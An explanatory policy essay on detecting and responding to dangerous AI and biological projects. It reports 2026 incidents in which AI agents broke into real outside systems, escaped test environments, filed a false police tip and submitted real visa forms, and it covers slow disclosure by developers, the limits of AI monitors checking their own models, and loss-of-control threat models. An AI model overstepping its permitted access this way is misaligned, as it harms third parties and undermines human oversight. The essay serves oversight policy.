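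For these routes, developers and independent testers would need to monitor AI systems for dangerous skills and hidden loyalties, and check what the systems do inside the companies that build them. Network operators would need to spot intrusions within hours, including at night. Parliaments, courts and auditors would need to know who can give orders to a government's AI, and which decisions still require a person who is free to refuse.

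## What turns a signal into a timely response?

DNA suppliers, electricity companies, sewage laboratories and AI developers already hold many of the records that could reveal a dangerous project. These records only serve as a warning once someone connects them with other evidence, believes what they suggest and has the power to act, and each of these steps leaves less time to respond. Japanese police had traces of nerve agent from near Aum Shinrikyo's compound four months before the Tokyo subway attack, but they were still preparing their raid when the attack took place.

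### Why most alarms are false

The *base rate* is the share of real threats among all the cases a monitoring system checks. When it is very low, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority checks 10 million customers of laboratory suppliers, and 1 in 100,000 is a real threat. The check catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless customers.

| | Customers | Flagged |
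|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are real, or about 1 in 1,000. An official who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time, and after a year of false alarms some officials might start doing that. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about 1 flag in 11 real. That would help far more than catching all 100 threats, which would add only one real flag.

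The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance that a customer is dangerous by a factor of 100, to 1 in 1,000. That can't justify a police raid, but it can justify a phone call or holding a parcel for a day. Nobody knows the true base rate. If it were 1 in a million, only about 1 in 10,000 flagged customers would be dangerous.

### What a second source adds

Suppose the authority can also check records of equipment purchases, and this check is just as accurate. Suppose too that the two checks are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of the same mistake in the other. If investigators look only at customers flagged by both, they keep about 98 of the 99 real threats but only 1,000 of the 99,999 harmless customers, so about 1 in 11 of the remaining cases is real. A third independent check would leave 97 threats and 10 harmless customers, so 9 in 10 would be real.

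If a visit to a laboratory costs $10,000, following up every flag from one check would cost about $1 billion. Visiting only the customers flagged by both checks would cost $11 million, but the authority would miss one more threat.

Few real sources catch 99% of threats. If two independent checks each caught half of 100 threats, requiring both to flag a case would catch only 25. An authority with weak sources would do better to keep investigating some cases with only one flag, and to move a case up the queue when it gets a second.

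The calculation fails badly when the sources are not independent. A vaccine company may order pathogen sequences and buy containment equipment for the same good reason. Suppose half the harmless customers flagged by the first check also set off the second check. About 50,000 harmless cases remain, and only about 1 in 500 of all the remaining cases is real. Investigators who assumed independence would think the chance was 1 in 11, more than 40 times too high.

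Two apparently separate warnings can also come from one source, as happened with Natanz if the Iranian exiles were repeating leaked American intelligence. Shared blind spots can instead hide a threat. If two DNA suppliers use the same list of sequences of concern, both will pass any dangerous sequence missing from it, so their agreement is little evidence that an order is safe.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

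AI developers face the same arithmetic when they search their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, it found a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

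Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is about one incident per 2.3 million flags. The first scan checked only for internet access, so most flags didn't imply misbehavior. Even so, a person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work.

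AI reviewers make searches on this scale practical. But a reviewer may not be independent if it is a version of the same model as the system it reviews. A model that treats an action as acceptable during a test might also fail to flag it in a transcript. The fourth incident was discovered because an outsider was about to look.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Another Anthropic case shows how long noticing and reporting can take. On 18 July 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, suggesting it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of the tip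 from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes a statement from the White House's AI task force that this group of incidents was discovered in late September. If that means about 25 September, Anthropic took 69 days to notice the tip and 12 more to tell the police. In a related case, a Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice visa form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department didn't hear about them until 8 October, more than four months after the first.

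Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the incidents had minimal real-world impact. This is a reason not to infer too much from the delay, since an event that hurt someone would probably attract attention sooner. But two organisations had a record of the false tip from the first day, and neither record stood out. The website's entry looked like ordinary spam, and Anthropic's was one transcript among an enormous number.

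Other companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health statistics site, then sent the news to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Early reports contain more mistakes, but they let the recipient start protecting itself sooner.

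Automatic monitoring could cut the time it takes to notice a problem from weeks to seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip, because that model was supposed to be using real web pages.

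### Deadlines that start too late

No federal law clearly requires American developers to report such incidents. Several other rules set deadlines, shown here with the White House's demand for comparison.

| Rule | In force from | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent case |
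| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| European Union, AI Act | Already in force | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office |
| White House task force | October 2026 | "Immediately" | Federal government |

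The state deadlines do not limit how long a developer takes to notice an incident, because they run from the moment the developer finds or suspects one. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Philadelphia tip, the police would have heard after 72 days instead of 81, while a 15-day limit would have made no difference. The IAEA's detection time, by contrast, starts when the material goes missing.

The reporting thresholds are also high. California's "critical safety incidents" include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They also include some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but only if these show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it, including the one in which OpenAI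 agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did report that incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would bring in warnings before anyone is hurt. The number of reports would also rise sharply, and most would be about trivial events, so the offices that receive them would need enough staff to sort them.

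The White House's timetable covers the companies' internal arrangements. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Good auditors might still help companies notice problems sooner, which no state deadline does.

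All these rules concern AI models and the companies that develop them. None requires anyone to report a large chip purchase, a new power connection for a data centre, a surge in orders for robot gears or unusual work at a contract laboratory. The November policy on synthetic DNA creates a separate channel for suspicious orders. Someone who needed a dangerous model, a laboratory and a large computing site could therefore leave traces with four industries, and no office would be responsible for comparing those traces.

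### What RAND found missing

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of governments in responding to loss of control, which it defines as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. It compares what detection, escalation and containment each require in an emergency with what developers and governments have in place.

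At the detection stage, RAND found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing themselves, with limited outside checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can modify an openly released model with little oversight.

At the escalation stage, companies' safety frameworks took different approaches, and none of the parties had clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. At the containment stage, ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and measures may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

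RAND's recommendations follow the same stages:

- for detection, a shared definition of loss of control, better standard tests, and more sharing of information, including tracking of computing resources;
- for escalation, clear protocols and regular exercises at AI companies, mandatory reporting, protected channels for whistleblowers, and closer coordination between countries and industries;
- for containment, measures that developers can apply quickly and flexibly, research on better ones, and stronger protection against theft of AI models.

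Mandatory reporting has made the most progress since July 2025, through the state laws. The lack of agreed thresholds for an emergency is a bigger problem for warning time, because officials will have to argue about what counts as one while the time to respond runs out. A rule written in advance, such as requiring a senior official to decide within a day of a confirmed escape, would settle most of that argument before the crisis. It would sometimes force a decision on poor evidence, but that drawback is worth accepting if the first permitted steps are small and easy to reverse.

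### Joining the records

Proposals for collecting signals mostly deal with one industry at a time.

| Record holder | Possible signal | Present or proposed channel |
|---|---|---|
| DNA suppliers | Suspicious orders | Reports to federal authorities under the November policy; a Senate bill would compare orders across suppliers |
| Chip makers | Buyers and quantities | Sales and customs records; RAND wants governments to track computing resources |
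| Power companies | Requests for large connections, heavy steady use | Records that governments can demand, but no routine reporting |
| AI developers | Incidents and dangerous behaviour | State and EU reporting; a planned federal early-warning system |

RAND's call for everyone involved to share information comes closest to joining them. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

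Joining all four kinds of record would probably help less than the simple arithmetic implies. A new commercial data centre needs both chips and power, so it sets off both signals for the same innocent reason. A vaccine researcher may ask an AI system about a virus and then order some of its DNA. The easiest records to match are therefore among the least independent. DNA orders and power connections are more likely to be independent, but few dangerous projects would show up in both. The most useful second source may be someone who can look at the same project in a different way, such as a laboratory's safety officer, an inspector or an employee with doubts.

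A government could join records by putting them all into one database and searching it for patterns, or by leaving them where they are and asking about a customer only after one source had flagged that customer. In the example of 10 million customers, the database would expose all of them to the authority, while the second approach would expose about 100,000, or 1%. But the second, more private approach would miss a project whose individual purchases all looked normal, the kind that the signatories of the June letter hoped suppliers' records would reveal.

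A shared database seems easier to defend for DNA orders than for electricity use, because the one in the Senate bill would hold only potentially worrying orders. Electricity use can reveal a lot about ordinary businesses and households, and monitoring sites smaller than a large data centre is unlikely to be worth the intrusion. A simple size limit would exclude nearly all these customers.

Companies also have reasons to object to sharing this information. A chip maker's customer list and a drug company's DNA orders are valuable to competitors, and a report about a hacked system can help other attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of organisations in its October disclosure partly for that reason. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and New York must let developers submit their summaries of catastrophic risks confidentially. This confidentiality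 probably makes companies more candid, but it also keeps other developers from learning about failures that their own systems might have. GovAI therefore wants regulators to pass the lessons on.

Some of this could start without a database. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's ability to spot AI threats, proposes regular interviews between officials and AI developers. A conversation every few weeks takes little effort, though interviews work only if people tell the truth. An official who also talked to DNA suppliers and power companies could notice a connection that no computer had been set up to find.

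### Who could act?

A DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a developer can switch off a model it controls. These are the fastest responses because nobody else has to agree. Once they no longer control the material or the model, someone with legal powers has to act. American police generally need a warrant to search a building, and a judge is unlikely to grant one based on a flag with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real.

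The state offices that receive AI reports have little power over the AI itself. California can send a report to its legislature, its governor or the federal government, and can fine a developer for breaking the law. New York's office oversees and enforces that state's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Future Society writes that "reporting is not response," and there is no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

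The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is the nearest thing to a federal authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the system through which AI companies will report breaches and other incidents. The task force has told companies that immediate disclosure is "not optional" but has not said how it would punish a company that failed to disclose. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

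The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could create a reporting regime. Thallam blames the recent incidents on faulty test environments that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, enforcing those standards would prevent many incidents and leave investigators with fewer false alarms.

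The decision is likely to reach the president's senior advisers. In RAND's exercises, participants play the committee of cabinet-level officials that recommends how the United States should respond to an AI crisis. Such exercises could speed up the decision at little cost, especially if real officials take part and learn which of them has the authority to order a shutdown.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China has added AI security incidents to the emergencies listed in its national response plan, which include earthquakes and epidemics. The listing makes AI the responsibility of officials who already run emergencies, though it doesn't prove that anyone there could respond well. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that existing international bodies prepare procedures they can use without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial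 Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

All of this assumes that a response could still succeed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A faster decision helps with the costly kind, but for the impossible kind, people would have to act before the first signal, by limiting which systems an AI could attack.
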